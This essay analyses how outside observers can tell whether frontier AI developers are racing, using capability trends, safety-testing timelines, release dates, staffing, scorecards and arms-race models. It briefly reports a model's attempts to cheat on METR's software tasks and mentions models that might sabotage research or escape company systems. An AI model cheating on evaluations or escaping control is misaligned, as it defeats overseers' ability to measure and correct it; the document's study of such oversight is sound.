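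For example, if OpenAI goes from 7 points a year to 14 in 2024, and Anthropic goes from 8 to 16 in late 2025, the industry's record rises by 14 points a year while OpenAI holds it and by 16 once Anthropic overtakes. Each company has doubled its pace, but the industry's pace has only a little more than doubled, not quadrupled. On this account, Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Coding assistants weren't good enough in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's break, so nostalgebraist asks why a similar break a year later should need a different explanation.

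METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than others do. But if nostalgebraist is right, we would also expect a lower figure, because OpenAI had already sped up during most of METR's baseline period.

Pretraining loss offers a partial check, since reinforcement learning doesn't affect it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that OpenAI's curve shows "remarkable acceleration" over roughly the past year. Reinforcement learning can't explain that, but more computing power, better pretraining methods or AI assistance could. Anthropic's curve ends with an unreleased November model whose loss is much lower than its predecessors', so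 at least some of Anthropic's latest gain also came from pretraining.

Both accounts may be partly right. A late change in training methods could have started Anthropic's acceleration in 2025, and AI assistance could have sustained or increased it in 2026, which is close to METR's view of the timing. If the new method caused most of the acceleration, the company's pace should settle at its new level. If AI assistance caused most of it, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve, and other developers with equally good assistants should speed up too. One year of scores is not enough to tell which contributed more.

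Google DeepMind reported in its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), that it had found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work, with humans still involved.

So a developer can automate parts of its research without significantly speeding up the whole. AI assistance may still have had an effect at Anthropic, which may use better tools or use them differently. Google's position also became less clear a month later, when its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been describing a change since October, or AI may have helped Google release smaller improvements more often without speeding up its overall progress.

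### Why acceleration is not proof of racing

One broadcaster ran the AP (2026) report of METR's finding under a headline about Anthropic "rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls". The contrast is fair, since Anthropic's chief executive had made one of those calls. But better methods, more chips and AI-assisted research would speed up a company's AI development even if it had no rivals.

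Competition may still have motivated the spending behind those improvements. A company might buy more chips because it is afraid of falling behind, in which case competition is the reason it went faster, even though the chips made the speedup possible. In July some Google DeepMind staff blamed burnout on feeling one step behind competitors, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Such pressure could lead a company to invest more, but it is only weak evidence of motive, since a company can have other reasons to invest.

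Rivalry can also hold back progress in a particular area. A Google DeepMind employee told Axios that the company had neglected agentic coding, in which AI systems carry out long programming jobs by themselves, while it "raced to defend search from ChatGPT". A company may also be racing even if its rate of progress is steady. It may be working much harder to maintain that rate because easy improvements are running out, or it may be cutting its safety tests, which a capability index doesn't measure.

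### From a trend to a possible sign of racing

An observer can still use a trend to look for racing, provided that the comparison leaves little room to choose the answer afterwards.

1. Choose the measure, the baseline period and the models to include before looking at the result. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much such choices can matter. The baseline should also suit the question. Anthropic's policy on AI-driven acceleration, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it, uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Someone looking for a new burst of racing would want a period just before the suspected burst began.

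2. Fit the trend for each company as well as for the industry, and allow for a jump as well as a change in slope. The industry's record can speed up because a faster company has taken the lead. If several companies speed up at different dates, the observer should ask when each one adopted the same method.

3. List the causes that don't depend on rivals, such as better methods, more chips and AI-assisted research. Estimate how much each one added and when it began. A cause that arrived after the trend break can't explain it. If there is evidence that a company bought chips or changed its methods because of a rival, that part belongs outside the list.

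4. Subtract what those causes explain, and treat only the remainder as a possible sign of racing. It also contains measurement error and any cause that the observer has missed.

METR's figures imply that Anthropic's pace rose from about 15 points a year to 29, an increase of 14. If AI assistance accounts for 80% of that increase, it explains about 11 points and leaves 3. But METR concluded only that AI assistance likely caused most of the acceleration, so the remainder could be from zero to 7 points. A late move to large-scale reinforcement learning could account for all of the remainder. On these figures, Anthropic's faster pace is not evidence that it was racing harder than before.

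## Signs of racing that outsiders can observe

Observers also look at a developer's conduct, since a capability trend can't settle whether it is racing. They ask how long it tests a model, whether it releases the model before the tests or documents are complete, and how close the release is to a rival's. They also look at the share of staff and computing power it gives to safety, its secrecy, departures of its safety staff, and any statement in documents or testimony that it hurried because of a rival. Developers that aren't racing also show most of these signs at times, so an observer has to know how much each one proves.

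### How much a sign should change an observer's mind

A sign is evidence of racing only if racing developers show it more often than others do. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks a developer is as likely as not to be racing, and that short testing periods appear in 60% of racing cases and 40% of other cases. The ratio of these two figures, 1.5, is called the likelihood ratio. If the developer's testing period is short, the observer multiplies the initial odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio. The result is odds of 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60%.

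Three independent signs of this kind multiply the odds by 1.5 three times, which gives odds of 3.375 to 1, or a probability of 77%. "Independent" means that, among racing developers, those with one sign are no more likely than the rest to have the others, and that the same holds among developers that aren't racing.

In practice, signs of racing often share a cause. A developer releasing a small update may test it briefly, write a short safety report and launch it in a busy month. If these three signs always appear together, the second and third add no evidence to the first, and the probability stays at about 60%. News reports can also share a source. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* both retell one Financial Times investigation, so they count as one piece of evidence.

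The absence of a sign is also evidence. If a sign appears 60% of the time when a developer is racing and 40% of the time when it is not, its absence multiplies the odds of racing by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. An observer who starts at even odds, checks seven independent signs of this kind and finds three should lower the odds to 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. Counting only the three signs found would raise the probability to 77%.

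Nobody knows the true frequencies, since measuring them would take many cases in which it was already clear who was racing. The calculation is still useful because it shows why an observer should ask how common a sign is among developers that aren't racing and whether it is separate from the signs already counted.

### Testing time

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers only days with new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The newspaper's sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). One current tester called the change "reckless".

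The published testing dates look less dramatic. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects them from evaluators' reports and from system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with a model. (miclchen drafted the list with Claude and spot-checked it.) METR had 6 days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and 7 days with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It then had three weeks with o3, one of the models in the Financial Times story, although OpenAI's system card lists 15 days, and three weeks with GPT-5 that summer. METR's testing time therefore grew in the same months that other testers complained of a cut.

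Both accounts can be true, because the six months for GPT-4 covered a whole testing program, while METR is one outside group, and other groups may have had much less time. An observer looking for a change in a developer's practice should compare how much time the same tester had with each model.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days in November 2025, six of them weekdays. It had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before the launch in February 2026. A race could explain the shorter period, but so could a smaller change between models or tests that the institute had already built. Testers' own limits can also reduce testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, that METR did not test GPT-5.5 directly in 2026 because METR lacked the capacity. The institute reported this in its scorecard of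 AI companies, the *AI Safety Index* (2026).

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for evaluating most serious risks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) found that outside evaluators still tend to get days instead of weeks, and that two of them had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also notes that longer evaluations take up a developer's staff time and can disrupt its release schedule. A company with no rivals would also have these reasons to keep testing short, so falling below the European standard is a better sign of too little care than of racing.

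The number of days also doesn't show what kind of access testers had. OpenAI has given some outside groups versions of its models with fewer safeguards and let some of them read a model's step-by-step reasoning. Testers may learn more in a week with that access than in a month with the public product. A developer that wanted to look careful could give testers a long time with an early, weaker version.

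Even a finished test may be inconclusive. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate the length of software task that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR trusted neither number and used other evidence, including test scores from OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

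### Releases before the work is complete

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. According to the passage of Anthropic's system card that miclchen quotes, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it needed would have taken a long time. Anthropic therefore released the model with one outside review unfinished, and said so. It may have thought its own tests were enough. To call this racing, an observer would need some reason to think Anthropic would have waited for Apollo if no competitor had been close.

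For some dangers, testing a model by its public launch is also too late. A model that might sabotage research or break out of a company's systems can do so as soon as staff start using it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders completed their safety tests only after the model was in broad use inside the company, while another developer said its outside tests came first. OpenAI also said that it monitors its internal coding agents for misbehavior, which reduces the risk of using a model before those tests are complete.

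Documentation can also lag behind model changes. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing it and had not mentioned them in the model card. It regarded the earlier Gemini 3.0 Pro as its last "new" flagship under its safety framework, and pointed to the fuller report it had published for that model. This may be a sensible way to treat small updates, but because developers decide for themselves which models are new, they could game this sign by calling a model an update to avoid publishing a full report.

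A launch date that no test result could change is a better sign of racing than a late document. Windows Central cited an earlier report that OpenAI had sent invitations to its 2024 launch party for GPT-4o before the safety team ran its tests. But businesses often fix launch dates in advance, so a fixed date is a sign of racing only if a rival's plans determined it.

### Release dates close to a rival's

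In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Each company had a nearly finished model before it could see the other's launch, although the timing looks like one company answering the other. METR had received its first version of OpenAI's model on 4 November, and the UK AI Security Institute began testing Anthropic's on 13 November, a day before METR reported its preliminary findings. These testing dates don't rule out the possibility that either company moved its launch by a week or two after hearing a rumor.

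Governments can also cause release dates to fall close together. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it within days. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26, but only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the government had asked for the limited start. Anyone who compared the two dates without knowing this might have attributed the timing to competition, when officials had partly set it.

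Launch dates are public, so outsiders can easily collect them and test whether they cluster more than chance would predict. But a shared cause would also produce a cluster, so clustering alone does not show that companies were racing. The date a company had planned before it heard about its rival's launch matters more, but usually only the company and a few testers or customers know it.

### Staff, computing power and secrecy

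A developer in a hurry might move people and chips from safety research to products, but outsiders can rarely check. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies roughly how many full-time technical staff worked in teams focused mainly on safety research, counting each person once and separating product safety from longer-term research. Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but did not give their sizes. Figures for safety's share of computing power are even harder to find.

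Developers do publish large funding commitments. OpenAI told the institute that its nonprofit foundation had committed $25 billion to health research and to "AI resilience", which includes safety testing and standards. The foundation is a separate body and will spend the money over an unstated period, partly on curing disease, so the figure doesn't show what share of OpenAI's own resources goes to safety.

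Even an accurately reported share of staff working on safety can mislead. In an invented example, a company grows from 1,000 people to 4,000 while its safety staff grow from 100 to 200, so their share falls from 10% to 5% although their number doubles. The company might have hired salespeople, with no effect on how carefully it builds models. Knowing whether it moved particular researchers or chips away from a safety project shortly after a rival's advance would be more informative, but a total doesn't reveal that. A company could also raise its share by relabeling engineers as safety staff.

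Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn about the other signs, and it may also be a sign of racing itself, since a developer that fears its rivals has more to hide. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the published report. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR reported that it did not change its conclusions or tone after the review, and it thought it reasonable for developers to check for trade secrets. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

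Any company with valuable methods would want to keep them confidential, whether or not it was cutting corners, so secrecy alone is weak evidence of racing. What a company hides matters more than how much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That statement lets a reader distinguish a company that protects its designs from one that conceals bad results. Anthropic later redacted most of METR's best evidence about Anthropic's research speed, which left readers with much less information.

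### Departures and recorded reasons

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches and helped draft its safety framework, left the company after three and a half years. He explained why in an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI was failing to take the care he thought necessary "as the company sprints from one launch to the next." An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) noted that OpenAI had cancelled a model over safety problems in the weeks before.

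The essay is better evidence than the departure, because Robinson had seen how OpenAI prepared 12 launches and made a specific criticism, that releasing systems and then fixing their safeguards guarantees periodic failures. But in the published extracts he blames OpenAI's culture and doesn't describe a test that the company cut because of a particular competitor. The extracts are stronger evidence that OpenAI took too little care than that rivals were the cause.

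Counting departures is less useful. To use invented figures again, a safety team of 100 people with a normal turnover of 15% a year would lose 15 even without a race. Some people leave because they have become rich or want different work, and others don't choose to leave. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentioned reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, with no known link to Robinson's resignation. Former employees' silence is also hard to interpret, because they may have signed agreements not to criticize the company. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute faulted Meta for enforcing such an agreement.

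The most useful evidence for an observer is evidence that a developer hurried because of a rival, but it seldom becomes public. The Financial Times's sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. However, some of those sources were outside testers, who would know how many days they had been given but might only be guessing at the reason. OpenAI's own account of hurrying its Navier–Stokes work is stronger evidence, but it concerned speed rather than safety.

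Anthropic included a reason of this kind in a policy it published in 2026. The company wrote that it would delay a potentially catastrophic model as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*. This is a form of competitor clause, a term that lets a developer relax its safeguards because of what rivals do. Anthropic stated in advance that its caution would depend partly on its competitors, which is close to the definition of racing. The policy doesn't show that Anthropic has ever cancelled a delay for this reason, but observers can watch for this the next time the company loses its lead.

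### Which signs deserve the most weight

The table compares the seven signs. The last column assumes that an observer has no other evidence.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How a developer could game it | Who has the data | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short safety testing** | Small update, automated tests, busy testers | Give testers a weak early version for longer | Developer and testers; system cards give some dates | Moderate, if the same tester had longer before |
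| **Release before tests or documents are complete** | Minor update or limited trial | Call a new model an update, or a launch a preview | Public launch dates; only the developer knows about internal use | Moderate |
| **Release close to a rival's** | New chips, trade events, government requests | Hold a finished model until a convenient date | Launch dates are public, planned dates private | Weak |
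| **Low share of staff or computing for safety** | Faster growth elsewhere, safety work inside product teams | Relabel staff or computing jobs | Developer | Weak |
| **Secrecy** | Trade secrets, security | Publish plenty of harmless detail | Developer; evaluators under confidentiality agreements | Weak |
| **Departures of safety staff** | Normal turnover, dismissals, new wealth | Require leavers to stay silent | Public statements; only the developer has full numbers | Weak as a count, moderate as testimony |
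| **Documents or testimony naming a rival** | Ordinary business talk, guesswork, excuses | Keep reasons out of writing, or blame a rival for an earlier decision | Developer, courts, regulators, whistleblowers | Strong if recorded before the event |

A stated reason for a rushed launch is stronger evidence of racing if it was recorded before the launch. Afterward, an executive may use a rival as an excuse, and a former employee may mistake poor management for racing. A manager's earlier message telling staff to drop a test so that the company could release first is much harder to explain away.

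Suppose, again with invented figures, that outsiders find such a message in 30% of cases where a developer is racing and 5% of cases where it isn't. If the probability of racing was 50% beforehand, finding a message would raise it to 86%. Failing to find one would lower it only to 42%, since most racing developers would leave no such message for outsiders to find. A sign can therefore be strong evidence of racing even if it is rare, and its absence doesn't clear a developer.

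The other strong sign is that a developer departs from its own schedule, because differences between companies in money or staff don't distort the comparison. A developer that cuts a planned test short might have found a quicker method or received a request from a government. If neither happened, and it shortened the test within days of learning about a competitor's launch, racing is the most likely explanation.

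Developers keep their test plans private, so outsiders cannot see when those plans change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, in which outside auditors use deep, secure access to non-public information to assess developers and check their safety claims. An auditor with that access could keep a copy of each test plan and disclose later changes without revealing the plan itself. A company could still game this by planning too little testing from the start, so the auditor would have to compare the plan with earlier ones.

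Speed, spending and rhetoric are the weakest evidence of racing. A company can go faster or buy more chips for reasons unrelated to its rivals. An executive can call for a slowdown while continuing development, or boast about winning without cutting any tests. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. If competitive talk appears in 90% of racing cases and 85% of others, hearing it raises a 50% probability of racing only to about 51%.

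### What company safety scorecards measure

Scorecards combine many signs into a single grade, and readers may take a low grade as proof that a company is racing. The best-known is the Future of Life Institute's index, which in July 2026 graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that people might lose control of), governance, and information sharing. Seven experts reviewed evidence up to 3 June. Each graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

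Anthropic ranked first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale from 0 to 4.3). OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, wrote that "the capabilities race has become more extreme". That is his own judgment, though he may well be right. The indicators cover matters such as watermarks on AI output, user privacy, military work and whistleblower protection, but none measures whether a company would have behaved better without competitors.

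A company can get a low grade without racing, because it is poor, careless or skeptical of extreme risks. Mistral came last with 0.33, and the reviewers complained that its leaders play down the dangers of frontier AI. A company that doesn't believe in a danger may take few precautions against it even if it has no rivals. The top grade doesn't rule out racing either. Anthropic led the index although the reviewers criticized it, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, for weakening its pledges to pause.

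The grades also depend on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute relies mostly on public information and acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. xAI's score fell from 1.17 in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 0.65 in the 2026 edition, the first for which the company did not answer the survey. The missing response may have lowered its score, but so may the serious gaps that reviewers found in its testing and the lack of evidence of a meaningful safety team.

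Small changes in a grade mean even less. OpenAI went from a C+ to a C when its score fell by 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28. Between the two scores, the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer, which could easily explain the drop.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is a narrower scorecard that rates companies' published policies criterion by criterion, with a fixed weight for each. For example, no company scored above 50% on whether outsiders replicate its evaluations. Separate criteria and fixed weights make the method easier to check than a panel's overall impression, but a company could raise its score by writing a better policy without following it.

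The evidence behind a grade is more useful than the grade to someone investigating a race. For example, OpenAI answered that outside tests ended after broad internal use. This is a dated statement about its own conduct, so an observer can compare it with OpenAI's answer in the next edition. If the order of testing and internal use changes, the observer can ask what OpenAI's rivals were doing at the time.

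## Testing whether one developer is reacting to another

Two AI companies may launch models in the same week because one is reacting to the other, or because each would have launched then anyway. Scholars of war have studied the similar question of whether countries that arm at the same time are responding to each other for more than a century. Their work suggests that an observer learns little from how fast both sides are moving, and more from what one side does when the other changes its behavior.

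### Richardson's equations

The standard model comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. He described the arms of two countries, *x* and *y*, with a pair of equations:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left side of the first equation is the rate at which the first country's arms are growing. The term *ky* is its reaction to the other country's arms, and a larger *k* means a stronger reaction. The term −*ax*, which Richardson called fatigue, slows the growth, because the more arms a country has, the more they cost and the harder it is to add to them. The constant *g*, which he called grievance, covers everything that pushes the country to arm regardless of the other side's arms. The second equation has the same form for the other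 country, with *l*, *b* and *h* in place of *k*, *a* and *g*.

*The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) explains that the model does not specify what *x* and *y* measure. They could be military spending, warships or missile accuracy. For AI developers, they could be chips, launches per year or weeks cut from a testing schedule. A developer might react to its rival on one of these measures but not on the others.

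If *a* and *b* are both 0.5 a year, and each country has a reaction of 0.3 and a grievance of 1, both settle at a level of 5. At that level, the reaction adds 0.3 × 5, or 1.5, the grievance adds 1, and the brake takes away 0.5 × 5, or 2.5. Both countries also settle at 5 if each has a reaction of 0 and a grievance of 2.5, even though neither then reacts to the other.

The difference appears only if one side changes its level of arms. If the rival's arms drop to zero and stay there, a country of the first kind falls to 2, where the grievance and the brake cancel out, while a country of the second kind stays at 5. Detecting a race therefore requires observing how a country responds to a change in its rival's arms, not only how many arms it has.

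Even a long record may not help if the two sides always move together. When *x* and *y* are equal, the first equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = (*k* − *a*)*x* + *g*, so an analyst can estimate the difference between *k* and *a* but not either value separately. A country with a reaction of 0.3 and a brake of 0.5 follows the same path as one with no reaction and a brake of 0.2.

Statisticians call this an identification problem, and it affected Richardson's own evidence. He took the exponential growth in the military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914 as support for his model. Smith points out that the same growth could come from pressures inside each country, such as arms makers seeking orders, or from two countries responding to a third. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic could both speed up because of Google, and comparing only those two would make them appear to be reacting to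 each other.

A developer can be racing even if its reaction to another developer is zero. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, competitive pressure would be part of *g*, along with innocent causes such as cheaper chips, so a test for reaction would not detect it.

Occasionally a government or company announces in advance how it will react to a rival. Before the First World War, Britain had a policy of keeping a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined, so anyone could work out roughly how it would respond to a new German battleship. Anthropic's competitor clause is a similar but less exact rule.

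Without such a rule, researchers have to estimate *k* from past data, usually by checking whether one country's arms grew faster after its rival's had risen. They must decide how to measure arms, how long a reaction takes, and what else to allow for, such as national income. Smith warns that researchers can therefore keep trying versions until one confirms what they already believed. A country's spending in one year also predicts its spending in the next very well, which leaves little for the rival's spending to explain.

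Most surveys of this research found little evidence of stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan were a partial exception, since their military spending from 1962 to 1997 fitted a pattern of action and reaction better than most rivals' did. Even that pattern seems to have broken down around the time both countries tested nuclear weapons. AI companies have changed their products, methods and finances far more in three years than most armies do in thirty, so an estimate of how one company reacted to another in 2024 may be of little use for 2026.

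### What counts as an arms race

Other researchers asked whether arms races lead to war, and their answers depended heavily on what they counted as a race. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. He smoothed the growth rate of each side's arms before the dispute, multiplied the two rates, and counted a high result as a race. Of the 28 disputes that followed a race, 23 led to war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

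Because the index multiplies the two countries' growth rates, it can give one country's buildup the same score as a race between two. Two countries growing at 10% a year score 100, as do a country growing at 50% and a neighbor growing at 2%. Wallace also split the world wars into many pairs of countries and counted each pair as a separate case, so much of his evidence came from two wars.

Paul Diehl tried to repeat the study in 1983 with a different index and different rules for counting disputes, and the link almost disappeared. In his data, 3 of 12 disputes that followed a mutual buildup led to war, compared with 10 of the other 74. If buildups made no difference, a gap that large would still appear about 30% of the time.

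Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) then combined the rival measures of an arms race with the rival lists of disputes. She found a positive and significant link between arms races and escalation whichever measure and list she used, though in the comparison shown here the link is much weaker than the one Wallace found.

| | Disputes after a race that led to war | Other disputes that led to war |
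|---|---|---|
| **Wallace** | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| **Diehl** | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| **Sample, using Diehl's measure of a race** | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

All three studies started with disputes and checked whether an arms race had come first, so they missed any race that frightened two countries into avoiding a dispute. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) dealt with this by first identifying races among long-standing rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. It still found that races made both disputes and war more likely.

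When studying haste at AI companies, it is better to list every major launch, including those that drew little attention, and apply the same definition of haste to each. Starting with famous launches or accidents and searching the previous months for signs of haste would make the same mistake, because it leaves out how often companies hurry, or don't, when nothing memorable follows.

Studies in this tradition often use a growth threshold, under which two sides are racing if both increase their arms by at least a set rate each year for several years. The result depends on the rate chosen. If two countries' arms both grow by 9%, 9% and 7% over three years, they are racing under a 7% threshold but not under an 8% one. A threshold is easy to check, and requiring each side to pass it separately avoids the flaw in Wallace's multiplication.

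But growth thresholds would be nearly useless for AI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues have been multiplying every year, so the two companies would always count as racing under any threshold borrowed from military budgets. A higher threshold would not help, because two companies can both grow very fast without either reacting to the other.

### Did the United States race?

Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist, argued in 1974 that the usual story of the nuclear arms race did not fit US behavior. According to that story, American officials overestimated Soviet forces, built too many weapons in response, and so provoked the Soviets into building more.

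Wohlstetter compared the long-range forecasts that US defense secretaries had given Congress with the numbers of missiles and bombers that the Soviets later deployed. He found 51 forecasts, most of which gave a low and a high figure. Even the high figure reached the true number only nine times. The officials had usually underestimated Soviet forces, and their forecasts did not improve with practice.

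US spending on strategic forces, meaning long-range nuclear weapons and defenses against them, also did not follow the expected upward spiral. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, cite a 1969 comparison in which Soviet spending on these forces was rising sharply and had reached $16–18 billion a year, while American spending had fallen to $8–9 billion. They also quote Harold Brown, a later defense secretary, on the Soviets: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

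*Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) gives an earlier example. Britain scaled back its naval program in the years before 1914, and Germany responded by building more warships. Both papers set out to rebut critics of US weapons programs, so their examples deserve some caution, but they make it hard to believe that restraint by one side reliably produces restraint by the other.

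Remarks like Brown's don't show that the other side wasn't reacting. Suppose a country with 1,000 missiles cuts its production from 100 a year to 20. A rival that has 400 and is trying to match the total still has a reason to build as fast as it can, because the total hasn't fallen. Brown's remark would be true of that rival even though it was reacting strongly. Whether the Soviets were in this position depends on whether they were watching American budgets or American stockpiles, and some later research found that the superpowers competed over stockpiles.

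A company that pauses AI development normally keeps its best model on sale, so a competitor trying to match that model has no immediate reason to slow down. If the competitor carries on, it may not be reacting to the other company, or it may still be catching up. An observer couldn't tell which until the competitor had caught up.

Germany may have built more ships because Britain was building less, rather than cutting back as people had hoped. If so, it was still reacting to Britain, but with a negative *k*. A developer might likewise treat a rival's delay as its chance to get ahead. A test for imitation alone would miss this, so the observer should look for a change in either direction.

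### A test using release dates

An observer can calculate how often launches should fall close together by chance. Suppose that developers A and B each release six models a year, and the observer suspects that B times its launches to follow A's. If the three-day windows after A's launches don't overlap, they cover 18 of the year's 365 days, or 4.9%.

If B chooses its dates without regard to A, each of its launches has a 4.9% chance of falling inside a window, so an average of about 0.3 launches out of six would do so. The probability of exactly three is 20 × 0.049³ × 0.951³, because there are 20 ways to choose three launches out of six. Adding the much smaller probabilities of four, five and six gives a probability of about 0.2% for three or more.

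| B's launches within three days of A's | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| **None** | 74% |
| **One** | 23% |
| **Two** | 3% |
| **Three or more** | 0.2% |

One launch soon after a rival's is therefore unremarkable. Three in a year would be very unlikely if B's launches were spread at random over the year, with a probability of 0.2%. This does not mean there is a 99.8% chance that B was reacting to its rival. The calculation is also unrealistic, because companies do not choose launch dates at random.

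Companies rarely launch on weekends or holidays. If B launches only on the roughly 250 working days in a year, and all 18 days in the windows are working days, the chance that three or more of its launches fall inside the windows by coincidence rises to 0.6%. Shared causes can raise it much further. Suppose both companies receive new chips at the same time of year and like to announce models around the same conferences, so all their launches fall in the same 120 days. The windows then cover 15% of the available days, and three or more of B's launches will fall inside them about 5% of the time even if B is not reacting.

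A leak could reverse the apparent order. If A hears that B will launch on Thursday and moves its own launch forward to Tuesday, B's model arrives two days after A's. The test would count this as B reacting to A, when A actually reacted to B. A rumor of a third company's launch can also mislead both A and B into hurrying in the same week.

One partial check is to compare the number of B's launches in the three days before A's launches with the number in the three days after. A shared cause, such as a conference or a chip delivery, should produce clusters on both sides, but if B is reacting to A, more of its launches should come after. The check fails if B tries to launch first, because those launches would also fall just before A's. Records of planned dates would be much better evidence. If B set its date in writing before it could have known A's, and then kept to it, the closeness is a coincidence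 or has a shared cause.

The observer's choices can also create an apparent pattern. Six developers form 30 ordered pairs, because A following B is different from B following A. Even if launch dates were random, about one of the 30 pairs would have two or more launches inside the windows in a typical year, so searching all the pairs and publishing only the most striking one would not show that one developer was reacting to another. Widening the windows from three days to seven raises the chance of three or more matches about elevenfold, to 2.3%.

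The definition of a release matters as much here as the definition of a race did for Wallace and Diehl. If counting previews and minor updates gives each company 20 releases a year, the three-day windows cover up to 60 days, and about three matches would be expected by chance. The observer should choose the pair of companies, the length of the window and the definition of a release before anyone looks at the dates.

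Even a sound result from this test would be evidence only about timing. B might have held a finished and fully tested model for a week to draw attention away from A, which would be a reaction but not racing.

### When something outside stops a rival

The equations suggest a better test: observe what a developer does when its rival suddenly falls behind. Observers can't cause this, but an accident or a government order sometimes does. Economists call such an event a natural experiment. It works best if the cause has nothing to do with the developer being studied, affects only the rival, comes as a surprise, and lasts long enough for the developer to change its plans.

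Suppose a fire at a data center delays A's next model by six months. B had planned four weeks of safety tests for its own model and now extends them to seven. To check whether B would have done this anyway, the observer looks at C, a developer that doesn't compete with A. If C extended its tests from four weeks to six over the same period, perhaps because of a new law, two of B's three extra weeks probably had the same cause. The remaining week may be a reaction to A's delay.

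This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that B and C would have changed by the same amount without the fire. This assumption is hard to defend for frontier developers, because there are few of them and nearly all compete with one another. A developer in a different business, such as one that makes only medical models, may be free of A's influence, but the difference in business may also make it a poor guide to what B would have done.

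The US government nearly created a natural experiment in June 2026. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company said that to comply it would have to disable both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The government lifted the restriction on 30 June.

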